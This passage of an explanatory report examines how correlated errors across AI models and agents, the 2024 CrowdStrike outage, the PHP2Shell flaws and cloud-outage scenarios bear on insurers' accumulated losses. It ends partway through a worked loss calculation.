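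Much of the similarity came from preference training, in which developers train a model to give the kinds of answers that people or other models rate higher. Begin and colleagues compared two sizes of the open model Tulu 3 before and after this step. The error correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the smaller model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the larger one.

When Begin and colleagues instructed each agent to take a different role, such as sceptic or subject expert, the correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.44 with no loss of accuracy. Firms also give their agents different instructions, so 0.68 may be too high for two firms using one model, even if both agents face the same question. The misconceptions may also raise the figure, since models learn many of them from the same public text.

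*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) helps explain where such correlations come from. In the experiment, 15 small models made rough estimates of unknown quantities. Across questions, the errors in two answers had a correlation of 0.91 when both came from the same model and 0.59 when they came from different models. Within each run of the experiment, the researchers then subtracted each model's average error on a question from its individual errors on that question. The remaining errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of between −0.01 and 0.03, or practically zero.

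Two copies therefore erred alike because the shared question pushed both answers the same way. Apart from that, their errors were independent. The prompt was another shared cause. Some runs used different versions of it, and when the researchers didn't account for which run each answer came from, the remaining correlation in one model reached 0.65. An agent framework that gives thousands of firms the same standard prompt could have a similar effect.

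### Models from different providers

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. Each model's error on a question was its forecast minus the outcome, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. The correlation between models' errors was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini. If these figures are right, asking all three gives little more information than asking one.

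The questions were settled between 2019 and 2025, and Spiro ran the models in 2025, so the models' training data may have contained some of the answers. Spiro flagged 27% of the questions as probable leaks because all three models gave the correct answer with more than 95% confidence. Without those questions, the average correlation was 0.78 instead of 0.77. This filter can't detect answers that leaked to only one or two of the models.

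*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) offers a better check, because it separates events that happened before the models' training data ended from those that happened after. The squared errors of six models from Anthropic and Alibaba had an average correlation of 0.42 on the earlier events and 0.62 on the later ones. Answers leaked into the training data therefore seem to make models look more independent than they are.

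A more serious problem is that a forecast's error depends partly on the outcome. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, because each error would be +0.5 or −0.5 depending only on what happened. Always answering 50% gives an average squared error of 0.25, and Spiro's models did little better, with averages between 0.21 and 0.25 on the questions without probable leaks. Much of the correlation may therefore arise because all three models knew little and were scored against the same outcomes.

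*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) avoids this problem by asking models which of two answers is better. Leading models from different providers had an error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between different versions of Google's Gemini. The correlation between a leading model and an open one was only 0.07. In this experiment, changing to a model of a different standard lowered the correlation far more than changing provider did.

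### Agents that carry out tasks

Agents can fail in more ways than a model answering a question, because they use tools and take many steps. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) tested agents by repeating an experiment from 1986. Knight and Leveson had asked 27 programmers to write the same missile-defence program independently, and found that the programs failed together far more often than chance would predict.

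Ron and colleagues gave the same specification to five coding agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which ran on 23 models and wrote in three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed an initial screen, and these programs then processed a million random inputs. Twenty-seven of the programs never failed. Two or more programs failed on 429 of the inputs, whereas about 115 such inputs would be expected if failures were independent.

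The 21 faulty programs form 210 pairs. The two programs failed on exactly the same inputs in 65% of pairs written by the same coding agent and 55% of pairs written by different agents. The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs used the circle that passes through all three points, although a smaller circle can sometimes contain them.

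The experiment used only one specification. Agents from rival companies took the same plausible shortcut, which passed a 200-case test because it gives the wrong result only on rare inputs.

Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, varied the model to test the effect of sharing one. They ran 18,000 missions in which one agent handed its work to another, and a program checked whether each agent had followed fixed rules. In a third of the missions, both agents ran on the same small Mistral model. One failed 39% of the time and the other 37%, so if the failures were independent, both would have failed in about 15% of these missions. Both actually failed in 36%. When at least one agent failed, both did 90% of the time.

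Some of this overlap must come from the handover, since an agent that receives bad work is likely to fail whatever model it uses. In a separate run by Bhardwaj and colleagues, the first agent used a Grok model that failed 2% of the time. The second agent still used the Mistral model, but it failed only 6% of the time.

In another arrangement, with no handover, agents received each mission separately and never saw one another's work. When two agents ran on the same model, both failed about 83% of the missions that at least one of them failed. Switching one agent to a different model cut this to about 62% if the new model came from the same company and 64% if it came from another. The percentage can fall simply because one agent is worse than the other, but the odds ratio, which allows for this, also fell. Using a model from a different company brought no consistent further benefit.

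Some failures don't repeat when the same model attempts the same task again. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) examines 22 models that each attempted 108 tasks three times using real tools. Models choose their steps partly at random, so the same model may use different tools on each attempt, and the paper attributes many failures to this variation rather than to a lack of ability. One firm's agent could therefore fail at a task that another firm's agent completes using the same model.

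*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026), a mathematical study of training, makes a similar distinction. If the training data lack a certain kind of case, every model trained on those data may fail on such cases. If the failure instead comes from randomness in training, repeating the training can produce a model that gets the case right.

### How much hard questions explain

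Models that have nothing in common can still fail together, because some questions are harder than others. Suppose half the questions in a test are easy and half are hard. Each of two models fails 5% of the easy questions and 55% of the hard ones, and on any given question they fail independently. Each model fails 30% of the test, so if all the questions were equally hard, we would expect both models to fail on 9% of them. With this mix of easy and hard questions, both fail on about 15%, which gives an error correlation of 0.30.

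In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) develop this into a general objection. They define monoculture as models agreeing more than independent models would, and argue that any measurement of it depends on what the analyst means by "independent". They re-examine the two leaderboards from the 2025 study by Kim and colleagues, which Nikhil Garg also co-wrote.

Their method comes from educational testing. It estimates the probability that model *j* gets item *i* right as

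Φ(*a*ᵢ × *θ*ⱼ + *d*ᵢ)

Here *θ*ⱼ is the model's ability, *d*ᵢ is how easy the item is, and *a*ᵢ is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. Jo and colleagues subtract this probability from the actual result (1 for right, 0 for wrong) and check whether the remainders are correlated between models. When they treated all items as equally easy, the models looked strongly correlated. When they let *d*ᵢ vary, most of the correlation disappeared, and some correlations became slightly negative.

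This doesn't prove that the models are independent, because the estimates of difficulty come from the models' own answers. Jo and colleagues repeated the HELM analysis using only OpenAI's models, which probably share much of their design and training data. These models showed almost no excess correlation, because any question that they all failed counted as hard. Their correlation appeared only as Jo and colleagues added models from other companies, some of which could answer those questions. A group of very similar models can therefore look independent when the analysis includes no different models for comparison.

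Jo and colleagues also prove that for any pattern of joint failures, however extreme, some baseline exists under which the models count as independent. Researchers will see monoculture everywhere if their baseline is too simple and nowhere if it is too flexible. Jo and colleagues advise them to choose a varied set of models and questions, justify what they allow the baseline to explain away, and check whether the result holds under other reasonable baselines.

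By these standards, Jo and colleagues consider the HELM result undecided. On Hugging Face, the models fell into two groups that matched their developers more closely than their accuracy or subject. The researchers conclude that some monoculture remains on Hugging Face.

Other evidence suggests that difficulty is only part of the explanation. The correlation of 0.42 in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* hardly changed after an adjustment for difficulty. However, the adjustment was based on which questions were hard for the open models, whose errors were only weakly related to those of the leading models, so it would have missed questions that are hard only for leading models.

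*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) used a stricter baseline for 38 models on ten tests. For each pair, it used the other 36 models to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was, then measured how much more often the pair agreed on wrong answers than this would predict. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, the pairs whose writing had the most similar patterns averaged 0.17, and the least similar pairs averaged 0.09. This excess is much smaller than the raw figures suggest. Hard questions may still account for some of it, because the baseline uses each model's error rate over the whole test.

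The agent experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues addresses the objection more directly, because the overlap in failures fell when one agent switched to a different model. Hard missions would make any two agents fail together, so mission difficulty cannot easily explain that drop.

The dispute matters less to an insurer than to a researcher. If thousands of agents meet the same hard case in one week, the losses occur together whether the agents fail because their models are alike or because any model would have failed. The cause matters mainly for deciding what to do, because using a different model helps only if the similarity between models caused the failures.

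### What several providers can prevent

A firm can run a task through several models and accept the majority answer. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested this with 12 models and 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 88% to 91%. That was only 44% of the improvement possible if the programs had failed independently, and the share was below 30% when all the programs came from one model.

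In the missile-defence experiment, voting among three programs reduced the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 to 131. Most of the improvement came from outvoting the occasional very bad program. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, compared with 419 times for the worst group of three. But voting couldn't correct the circle mistake when at least two of the three programs made it. Similarly, an insurer's diversification removes losses specific to individual policies but not those that many policies share.

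Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often every model fails on the same problem. All 67 models, from 21 providers, were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), so no choice among them would have helped on those 17. A standard statistical model fitted to the average correlation between pairs of models predicted that all would fail on only 2.1%. Because 17 is a small number, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

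Correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often a whole group fails together. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time, and no two models' errors are correlated. All three might be wrong together a quarter of the time, or never, depending on whether the third model is wrong when the other two both are. An insurer that builds its worst case from pairwise correlations could therefore misjudge how often many losses occur together.

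The answer format also had a large effect on how often all the models failed together. In a set of 130 multiple-choice science questions, at least one model got each question right. When Chen removed the options from 79 similar questions and asked for free answers, every model got the same 10 wrong. Most agents do open-ended work, so the second result is probably more relevant to them.

The provider is a weak guide to how different two models are. On one of Chen's test sets, the average correlation was 0.53 between models from the same provider and 0.46 between models from different providers. On another, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38. An insurer that counted each provider as a separate risk would overstate its diversification against weaknesses that models acquire in training.

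Using several providers still protects against failures that begin at one of them. If OpenAI releases a faulty update, agents on Anthropic's models don't receive it, however similar the two companies' models are. In the earlier example of a portfolio split among three models, each model had its own shock. That assumption is reasonable for updates but not for a trick that fools all three.

### From shared questions to separate losses

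Real firms rarely ask their agents the same question at the same moment. The circle mistake affected about 400 inputs in a million. Suppose 1,000 firms each used a program with this mistake on their own unrelated data. The programs' errors would have a correlation of 1 on identical inputs, but the firms' losses would be independent, as in the earlier example of the unusual file names.

A simple calculation shows how large the difference can be. Suppose two firms each give an agent one task. Let *ρ* be the error correlation when both agents face the same case, *s* the chance that they do, and *c* the chance that an error causes a loss. If the cases are otherwise unrelated, and each error turns into a loss independently of the other, then for rare errors

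loss correlation ≈ *s* × *c* × *ρ*

Only the shared cases create covariance, so the covariance is multiplied by *s*. It is also multiplied by *c*², because both errors must cause losses. The variance of each firm's loss is multiplied by about *c*, so one *c* remains in the ratio of covariance to variance.

With *ρ* = 0.68, *s* = 1% and *c* = 10%, the loss correlation is about 0.0007, so the effective number of a very large portfolio could reach about 1,500. An insurer that used 0.68 as the loss correlation would put the limit at about 1.5 and conclude that 10,000 policies were hardly safer than one. The values of *s* and *c* are illustrative, and none of these experiments measured either.

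Kim and colleagues' hiring simulation comes closest to representing separate firms. Twenty employers ranked the same applicants, and each interviewed its top quarter. If they had chosen at random, 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen AI model, about 20% received none. Some of this overlap in rejections is reasonable, because good recruiters would also agree on the weakest candidates. But every employer saw the same résumés and used the same job description, so *s* was 1.

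The value of *c* depends on permissions, backups and human checks. When an agent acts without review, there is no person to filter out the model's errors. Spiro looked for signs that people absorb the models' errors, using 179 Metaculus questions that were open before and after ChatGPT launched. The crowd's forecasts moved towards those of the models, but no more than their general movement towards the truth would explain. The test was too weak to rule out a small effect, and Metaculus users are unusually skilled forecasters.

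In some situations *s* is close to 1, as with the new government invoice format or a hidden instruction that an attacker sends to thousands of agents. Error correlations are most informative here because many agents face the same input. However, the correlations would need to be measured on that kind of document or attack, and most of these experiments used exam questions, forecasts and programming problems.

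The experiments also compare fixed versions of models, so they cannot show what happens when a provider releases a faulty update, the event that could hurt an insurer most. An update like the one in the opening example raises the risk at every firm that uses the model, even if no two firms give it the same task. A high error correlation can therefore overstate how closely losses move together in an ordinary year, and a bad update could still cause losses at many firms even if the correlation is low.

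To estimate the shock directly, researchers would have to run many deployments, each with its own tasks and permissions, before and after an update. They would then count how many more deployments suffered a loss after the update.

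## The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals, banks and shops. Although no AI agent was involved, the outage is the closest thing to a test of how far a bad update spreads, because thousands of organisations in different industries received the same change from the same supplier within 78 minutes. The resulting insurance claims also provide evidence about losses.

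### How one file crashed 8.5 million computers

CrowdStrike's main product, Falcon, puts a program called a sensor on each computer to watch for signs of an attack. On Windows, part of the sensor runs as a driver in the kernel, the core of the operating system, and starts early in the boot process so that malware can't start first. Windows closes an ordinary program that tries to read memory it can't access, but the whole computer crashes if a kernel driver does the same.

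CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two ways the company updated Falcon. CrowdStrike released new versions of the sensor first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Rapid Response Content, small files describing the behaviour the sensor should look for, had neither safeguard. Channel File 291, the file that caused the outage, was Rapid Response Content, so even customers running an older version of the sensor could receive it.

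The fault began in February 2024, when version 7.11 of the sensor added a way to detect attacks through named pipes, which Windows programs use to exchange data. The definition of the new feature listed 21 fields to compare, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how the mismatch survived for almost five months:

- The automated tests used 12 cases, all with a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard accepts anything, so the sensor never had to read the missing value.
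- A stress test in March also used a pattern that matched any value, and the sensor passed.
- CrowdStrike released four patterns to customers in March and April. None of them used the 21st field, and all worked normally.
- On 19 July, CrowdStrike released two more patterns, one of which required a specific value in the 21st field. The program that checked files before release approved both because it assumed that the sensor would supply 21 values.

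The sensors then looked for a 21st value, read past the end of the list and crashed Windows. A check on the length of the list would have prevented the crash, and CrowdStrike added one six days later.

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27. It could crash only Windows computers that had version 7.11 or later of CrowdStrike's software and were online during those 78 minutes. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the file affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Microsoft attributed the wide disruption to CrowdStrike's use by large organisations that run critical services.

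Repair took much longer because many of the broken computers kept crashing before they could download the corrected file. CrowdStrike's *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts* gave a workaround for these machines. GeekWire reported that someone had to start each one in safe mode, a stripped-down version of Windows, and delete the faulty file. By 29 July, ten days after the outage, about 99% of the usual number of sensors were online again.

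CrowdStrike distributed the correction quickly, but it helped only the machines that the fault had not already disabled. This weakens the argument that a supplier can repair a shared fault as fast as it spread.

### What the loss estimates count

Several companies published estimates within two weeks. Parametrix, which insures businesses against failures of cloud and other digital services, estimated the direct loss to the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, at $5.4 billion. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) excluded Microsoft and put the insured part of the loss at $540 million to $1.08 billion, or 10% to 20% of the total. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024) took those percentages from past studies, not from claims after this outage.

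CyberCube estimated insured losses of $400 million to $1.5 billion under standalone cyber policies worldwide. The reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter estimated $300 million to $1 billion. It took similar events from commercial cyber models and adjusted them for the Windows versions involved, CrowdStrike's market share and the length of the outage (*A Closer Look*, 2024). It counted only business interruption, meaning lost income and extra costs while systems are down, whether the policyholder's own systems failed or those of a company it relied on.

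Guy Carpenter also reported that Guidewire Cyence, another modelling company, estimated a loss of $1 billion to $3 billion, but that figure was for economic losses. The insurer Coalition estimated losses of $270 million to $960 million for US cyber insurance alone, according to Artemis' *PCS designates CrowdStrike as a cyber catastrophe loss event*.

| Company | What it counted | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
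| Parametrix | Direct economic loss of the Fortune 500, without Microsoft | $5.4 billion |
| Parametrix | Insured part of that loss | $540 million to $1.08 billion |
| CyberCube | Insured loss under standalone cyber policies worldwide | $400 million to $1.5 billion |
| Guy Carpenter | Insured business interruption loss worldwide | $300 million to $1 billion |
| Coalition | Insured loss under US cyber policies | $270 million to $960 million |
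| Guidewire Cyence | Economic loss | $1 billion to $3 billion |

The estimates of insured losses overlap, but they don't independently confirm one another. Guy Carpenter worked from other companies' models, and Parametrix applied a ratio from earlier events. None of the companies had a settled set of claims to use.

The estimates of economic loss conflict. Guidewire Cyence's upper figure is well below Parametrix's figure for the Fortune 500 alone, even though Parametrix left out the knock-on losses of those companies' customers. The two estimates probably covered different firms or different costs. Guy Carpenter's table also lists Guidewire Cyence's estimate beside the estimates of insured losses and expresses it as 6% to 19% of cyber insurance premiums, so readers could easily mistake an economic loss for an insured one.

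### The same file, very different losses

Parametrix's breakdown shows how unevenly the losses fell across industries.

| Industry | Fortune 500 firms affected | Estimated direct loss | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | About three quarters | $1.94 billion | 36% |
| Banking | About three quarters | $1.15 billion | 21% |
| Airlines | All six | $860 million | 16% |
| Manufacturing | About 6 of 130 | $36 million | Under 1% |
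| All others | Varied (43% in retail and wholesale) | About $1.4 billion | 26% |

Healthcare and banking bore 57% of the loss but earned only 20% of the Fortune 500's revenue. Parametrix concluded that insurers could diversify by covering more industries. Software companies, for example, mostly run their cloud servers on Linux, which the update didn't affect.

The average loss of $44 million per Fortune 500 company in Parametrix's press release covers only the roughly 125 companies that the outage disrupted. Across all 499 companies in the analysis, the average is about $11 million. An insurer that applied the $44 million to every large policyholder would overestimate its loss by a factor of four.

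Nearly 60% of the Fortune 500, or about 300 companies, used CrowdStrike. If all the disrupted Fortune 500 companies were CrowdStrike customers, the outage caused losses at roughly 40% of its customers in this group. Guy Carpenter estimated that the outage affected less than 1% of all companies with cyber insurance. Insurers of large corporations therefore faced a very different shock from insurers of small shops.

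Even among the airlines, losses varied widely. Gorelick (2024) reported that Delta's chief executive put the airline's cost at $500 million, while United later claimed $113.6 million. Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and United more than 1,600. CrowdStrike blamed Delta's slow recovery on outdated computer systems, but Delta disputes this. In either case, a shared cause can lead to losses at many firms, while conditions at each firm determine how much it loses.

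### Why insurers paid only a small part

Most cyber policies start to pay for business interruption only after a waiting period, which Guy Carpenter put at 4 to 12 hours. A firm that restored its systems sooner had no claim. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler pointed out that the correction was available before most Americans woke up, so many US companies probably never reached the end of an 8-to-12-hour wait. The timing helped insurers, because a faulty file released at 10 a.m. in New York would have reached more office computers that were switched on and interrupted a full day's work.

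Coverage also depended on the cause of the outage. Some policies cover business interruption only after a malicious act, and CrowdStrike's mistake was an accident. Policies that cover accidents usually do so through a separate "system failure" clause, sometimes with a lower limit. IRMI, which publishes guides to insurance policies, listed the lack of this cover among the hurdles to a claim, but an expert interviewed by S&P Global thought that most buyers of cyber insurance had some element of it.

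Firms could also dispute whose system had failed, because the crashed computers belonged to the policyholder but the fault came from a supplier. IRMI thought a firm would probably need contingent business interruption cover, which pays when someone else's systems fail. Guy Carpenter treated crashes on a firm's own computers as ordinary business interruption and reserved contingent cover for firms that relied on a CrowdStrike customer. Payment depends on the wording of each policy, so two firms with identical outages could receive different amounts.

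Large companies bear the first part of any loss themselves, and their policy limits are often low compared with what a long outage costs. Parametrix gave these reasons for its 10% to 20% ratio.

Insurers avoided several other costs because the outage was an accident. The file didn't steal or corrupt any data, so firms had little reason to pay for investigators, notify customers or restore records. Guy Carpenter estimated that a ransomware attack on a widely used operating system could cost insurers $600 million to $2 billion, about twice its estimate for this outage. A faulty AI agent that deleted records could cause some of those extra costs without any attacker.

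### One policy worked through

Suppose a distribution company loses $50,000 an hour when its computers are down. Its policy covers system failure, has a 10-hour waiting period and pays at most $1 million. Many insurers treat the waiting period as a deductible, so the policy never pays for the first 10 hours. With Coalition, if the outage lasts longer than the waiting period, cover generally applies from the start of the outage.

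| Hours down | Company's loss | Payment if the first 10 hours don't count | Payment if the waiting period is only a trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | $400,000 | $0 | $0 |
| 12 | $600,000 | $100,000 | $600,000 |
| 24 | $1.2 million | $700,000 | $1 million |
| 72 | $3.6 million | $1 million | $1 million |

If the policy covered only malicious events, it would pay nothing in any of these cases.

With the first kind of waiting period, doubling the outage from 12 to 24 hours doubles the company's loss but multiplies the insurer's payment by seven. If a shared fault stops 1,000 such companies, the insurer pays nothing for an 8-hour outage, $100 million for a 12-hour outage and $700 million for a 24-hour outage. A waiting period excludes almost all losses from short shared outages, but it protects the insurer much less once thousands of firms have passed it together. The small share of losses that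 was insured in July 2024 therefore can't be applied to a longer outage.

United's dispute with one of its insurers shows how a very large policy works. ch-aviation reported that United had to bear the first $50 million of any loss itself (the retention) and had up to $200 million of cover above that. If United lost $113.6 million, as it claims, its insurers owe $63.6 million, or 56% of the loss.

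Eight insurers shared this cover. Homesite's part was $5 million above the first $95 million. That $95 million must include United's retention, since otherwise the claim would not reach Homesite's layer. United's figure includes $20.4 million for passengers' meals, hotels and travel credits, which Homesite calls a voluntary expense and United says the law required. If that amount is excluded, the loss is $93.2 million and Homesite owes nothing instead of its full $5 million.

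### Did the first estimates hold?

United sued Homesite in July 2026, alleging that it was the only one of the eight insurers to refuse payment. Homesite has asked the court to rule that it owes nothing. It also argues that other companies have already compensated United for some of the same losses.

Such disputes help explain why the final cost to insurers is still unclear. By early August 2024, more than 200 clients of the broker Marsh had given notice of possible claims, but a notice may not lead to a payment. Carrier Management (2024) reported that Moody's expected a lengthy process because cyber policies have no standard wording. Property Claim Services, which compiles insurers' losses from large events, expected the total to exceed $250 million and began collecting data. No industry total for claims paid appears to be public.

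Evidence since the outage suggests that the early estimates were not far too low. The insurer Beazley kept its profit guidance within days of the outage, according to Insurance Journal's *Insured Losses From CrowdStrike Outage Could Reach $1.5B, CyberCube Says* (2024). Almost a year later, Insurance Insider US's *The legacy of CrowdStrike's outage, one year on* cited industry sources who described the financial effects as negligible. That description fits the lower estimates better than CyberCube's upper figure of $1.5 billion, which was a tenth of a year's premiums, but it is too vague to show whether losses were closer to, say, $300 million or $700 million.

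The courts may still shift some of the cost between companies. Delta and CrowdStrike sued each other in October 2024. Delta wants at least $500 million, while CrowdStrike relies on a contract clause that limits damages (Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2024). Delta also alleges that CrowdStrike pushed the update to customers who had not enabled automatic updates (Insurance Journal, 2024). In June 2025, a federal court dismissed a class action by airline passengers against CrowdStrike because federal law blocks state-law claims about airline services. Stronger defences of this kind leave more of a shared loss with the supplier's customers and their insurers.

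### A flaw on 70% of websites

CrowdStrike's file reached fewer than 1% of Windows computers. The programming language PHP is far more common, and is behind an estimated 70% of websites, according to one account collected in *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026). In October 2026, PHP turned out to have two critical flaws, together nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run programs on a web server without logging in. They affected versions going back to 5.4.0, released in 2012.

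Amazon detected an attempt to use the flaws on 17 October, four days before PHP's developers released corrected versions, and technical details also leaked before the release. *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) describes mass patching worldwide, and some websites went offline as a precaution. These interruptions were also simultaneous losses from a shared cause, although the sites' owners could choose when to shut down and for how long.

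Accounts differ on how widespread the attacks were. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reported "mass activity" soon after the corrected versions came out. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported confirmed exploitation but no mass attacks. Both can be right if most of the activity was scans and failed attempts. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026), a study of decoy servers, recorded attempts from only nine internet addresses in the first 48 hours. The decoys couldn't show whether an attack would have succeeded.

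Reports in November were less reassuring. Early in the month, Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, described the flaws as ravaging servers. On 23 November, Arghire reported in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* that another flaw had reopened a similar route for attackers. There seems to be no reliable count of compromised websites, and an attacker who installed a backdoor on a server in October might not use it for months. The flaws may still cause large losses, but they did not cause them everywhere in one morning, as the CrowdStrike outage did.

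### Sharing a flaw and triggering it

The CrowdStrike mismatch also sat harmlessly in customers' sensors for 142 days, because no file used the 21st field. On the last of those days, CrowdStrike sent a file that did use it to every online sensor, and the sensors accepted the file automatically. Customers had no time to respond, and the crashes did not depend on an attacker finding vulnerable customers.

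To exploit the PHP flaws, by contrast, an attacker had to reach each server and make the attack work there. Meanwhile, owners could install the correction or disconnect. Suppose that each day attackers succeed against a fraction *a* of the firms that are still vulnerable, while a fraction *p* of them install the correction. The share of firms that eventually suffer a loss is

*a* / (*a* + *p*)

If *a* is 1% and *p* is 30%, about 3% of firms suffer a loss. If only 5% of firms patch each day, about 17% suffer a loss. These rates are illustrative, and attackers who automate their work can raise *a* sharply, as happened with the Windows worms of the early 2000s. In the CrowdStrike case, the trigger arrived before anyone knew a correction was necessary, so *p* was effectively zero.

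An insurer therefore needs to know a supplier's market share, who can trigger a flaw, how quickly they can do so, and whether firms can protect themselves first. A weakness in an AI model that someone can exploit only by sending a particular message to each agent is closer to the PHP case, while a change that the model provider makes for every customer overnight is closer to the CrowdStrike outage.

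Few suppliers could have caused the same damage because, as Guy Carpenter noted, most lack such direct access to the operating system. Security companies need to update their products quickly because attackers keep changing their methods, and CyberCube found that most customers of comparable products accept updates automatically. It pointed out that this creates a problem for insurers, because a measure that prevents most ordinary losses can also cause a large loss across many policyholders. An insurer may therefore reasonably charge a firm with good security software less for ordinary claims and more for catastrophes.

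### What one event says about frequency

Using its model, CyberCube estimated that the outage was between a 1-in-2-year and a 1-in-6-year loss for the industry, but also said it could be the largest single insured loss in the 20 years of dedicated cyber cover. These statements are hard to reconcile unless the risk has changed. If a loss this large had a one-in-six chance of occurring each year, the chance of avoiding one for the previous 19 years would be only about 3%. The risk has probably grown because insurers now cover more firms and those firms depend more on shared suppliers, so the same kind of failure costs more than it did in 2010.

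Counting past events gives an insurer little help in estimating how often outages like this one will occur. If the insurer treats the outage as the only event of its kind in ten years and assumes that such events arrive independently at a constant rate, a standard 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about once in 400 years to once in 22 months.

The count also depends on which events are included. The outage may be the only time that a security company's faulty file has crashed millions of Windows computers. But Guy Carpenter counted five mid-sized cyber catastrophes between May 2023 and August 2024, including attacks on the health payments company Change Healthcare and the car-dealership software company CDK Global. That is about four a year, although starting the count with the first event overstates the rate. S&P Global (2025) added a later example, a ransomware attack on the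 MUSE software used at airports including Heathrow, Brussels and Berlin.

Guy Carpenter warned that several such events in one year could together cost insurers more than 10% of their premiums, even if none was severe alone. In CyberCube's model, 1-in-200-year losses reach 234% of premiums, or about $35 billion on premiums of $15 billion. The highest estimate for the CrowdStrike outage is less than a twentieth of that, so insurers can learn very little from it about the extreme years for which they hold capital.

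The outage is better evidence about how many firms suffer a loss after a shock, how long repairs take and which policies pay, but this evidence applies most directly to similar software. Parametrix found that healthcare companies, which the outage hit hard, are less exposed to outages at the main cloud providers, and it advised insurers not to model cloud failures on this event alone.

CrowdStrike has also changed the release process that led to the outage. It now releases Rapid Response Content in stages, checks the results before each wider release and lets customers decide when to receive it. An insurer that adds the July 2024 outage to its records without adjusting for these changes would be measuring the risk of the old process.

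## Cloud outages and the scenarios insurers build for them

No leading cloud provider seems to have failed for a week, so insurers have no claims from such an event. They estimate the cost by building accumulation scenarios, in which they describe a failure, work out which policyholders would lose money and add up what the policies would pay. Zhu (2026), in *Insurance of Agentic AI*, notes that cyber insurers relied on scenarios and catastrophe models before they had extensive claims data, and expects insurance for AI agents to develop similarly. Trout and colleagues urge risk modellers to write formal scenarios for AI catastrophes too. Cloud scenarios are the obvious precedent, and outages in 2025 and 2026 provide a partial check on them.

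### How to build a scenario

*Cloud Down* (2018), a report by the London insurance market Lloyd's and the risk-modelling company AIR Worldwide, estimated what 12.4 million US businesses would lose if a leading cloud provider went down. The dollar figures are old, but Lloyd's and AIR published most of their assumptions, so readers can follow the calculation.

The modeller begins by mapping which firms depend on which provider. In 2018, most insurers didn't ask policyholders which providers they used, so the usual shortcut was to rely on market share. If a provider had 30% of the market, the insurer assumed that a failure would affect 30% of its portfolio. Lloyd's and AIR tested this shortcut on Dyn, an internet address service with about 4% of its market, which failed in October 2016. They repeatedly drew 100 companies at random from a large set. Only about 20% of the samples contained exactly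 four Dyn customers, the number expected from its market share, and another 20% contained six or more.

Their alternative was to map each firm's suppliers from outside, using its internet address records, web pages and job advertisements. For one sample portfolio and an outage of up to a day, the market-share method gave an average insured loss of $177 million, while the map gave $124 million. Across the whole US market, the two estimates differed by only 9.3%. But even a good map doesn't show what a firm uses the provider for, which could be only its website or its whole order system.

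The next step is to specify the failure. Lloyd's and AIR assumed that the provider went down in every region at once, and they left the cause open. They chose three outage lengths: half a day to a day, 3 to 6 days, and 5.5 to 11 days. In the middle version, no customer gets service back before day 3, and customers then recover at a steady rate until day 6. They had data on too few long outages to derive this recovery pattern from it.

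They then estimated each firm's loss:

loss per day = daily turnover × share of turnover affected × gross profit ratio

The gross profit ratio is the fraction of turnover left after subtracting the cost of producing what the firm sells. The formula includes it because a firm that sells less also spends less on production. For the share of turnover affected, Lloyd's and AIR used the percentage of sales each industry makes electronically, which was 60.9% in manufacturing, 27.7% in wholesale and 6.4% in retail.

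This measure is a crude substitute for dependence on the cloud. It includes orders placed by email, and a customer who can't order from a factory during an outage may place the same order later. Lloyd's and AIR assumed that manufacturers lose nothing in the first 12 hours because they hold inventory. Manufacturers still suffer 58% of the economic loss in their scenario where the largest provider fails for 3 to 6 days.

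Lloyd's and AIR also assumed that, within a week, 80% of companies with turnover above $1 billion and half of smaller ones would get a backup working, which would cut their losses by 30% to 50%. They drew these figures partly from surveys of how well companies had prepared for disasters.

Suppose a wholesaler has a turnover of $200,000 a day and a gross profit ratio of 30%. With 27.7% of its turnover affected, it loses about $16,600 a day. After two days it switches to a backup that cuts the loss by 40%. The provider restores its service after five days, and the wholesaler's loss then falls steadily to zero over one more day. In total it loses

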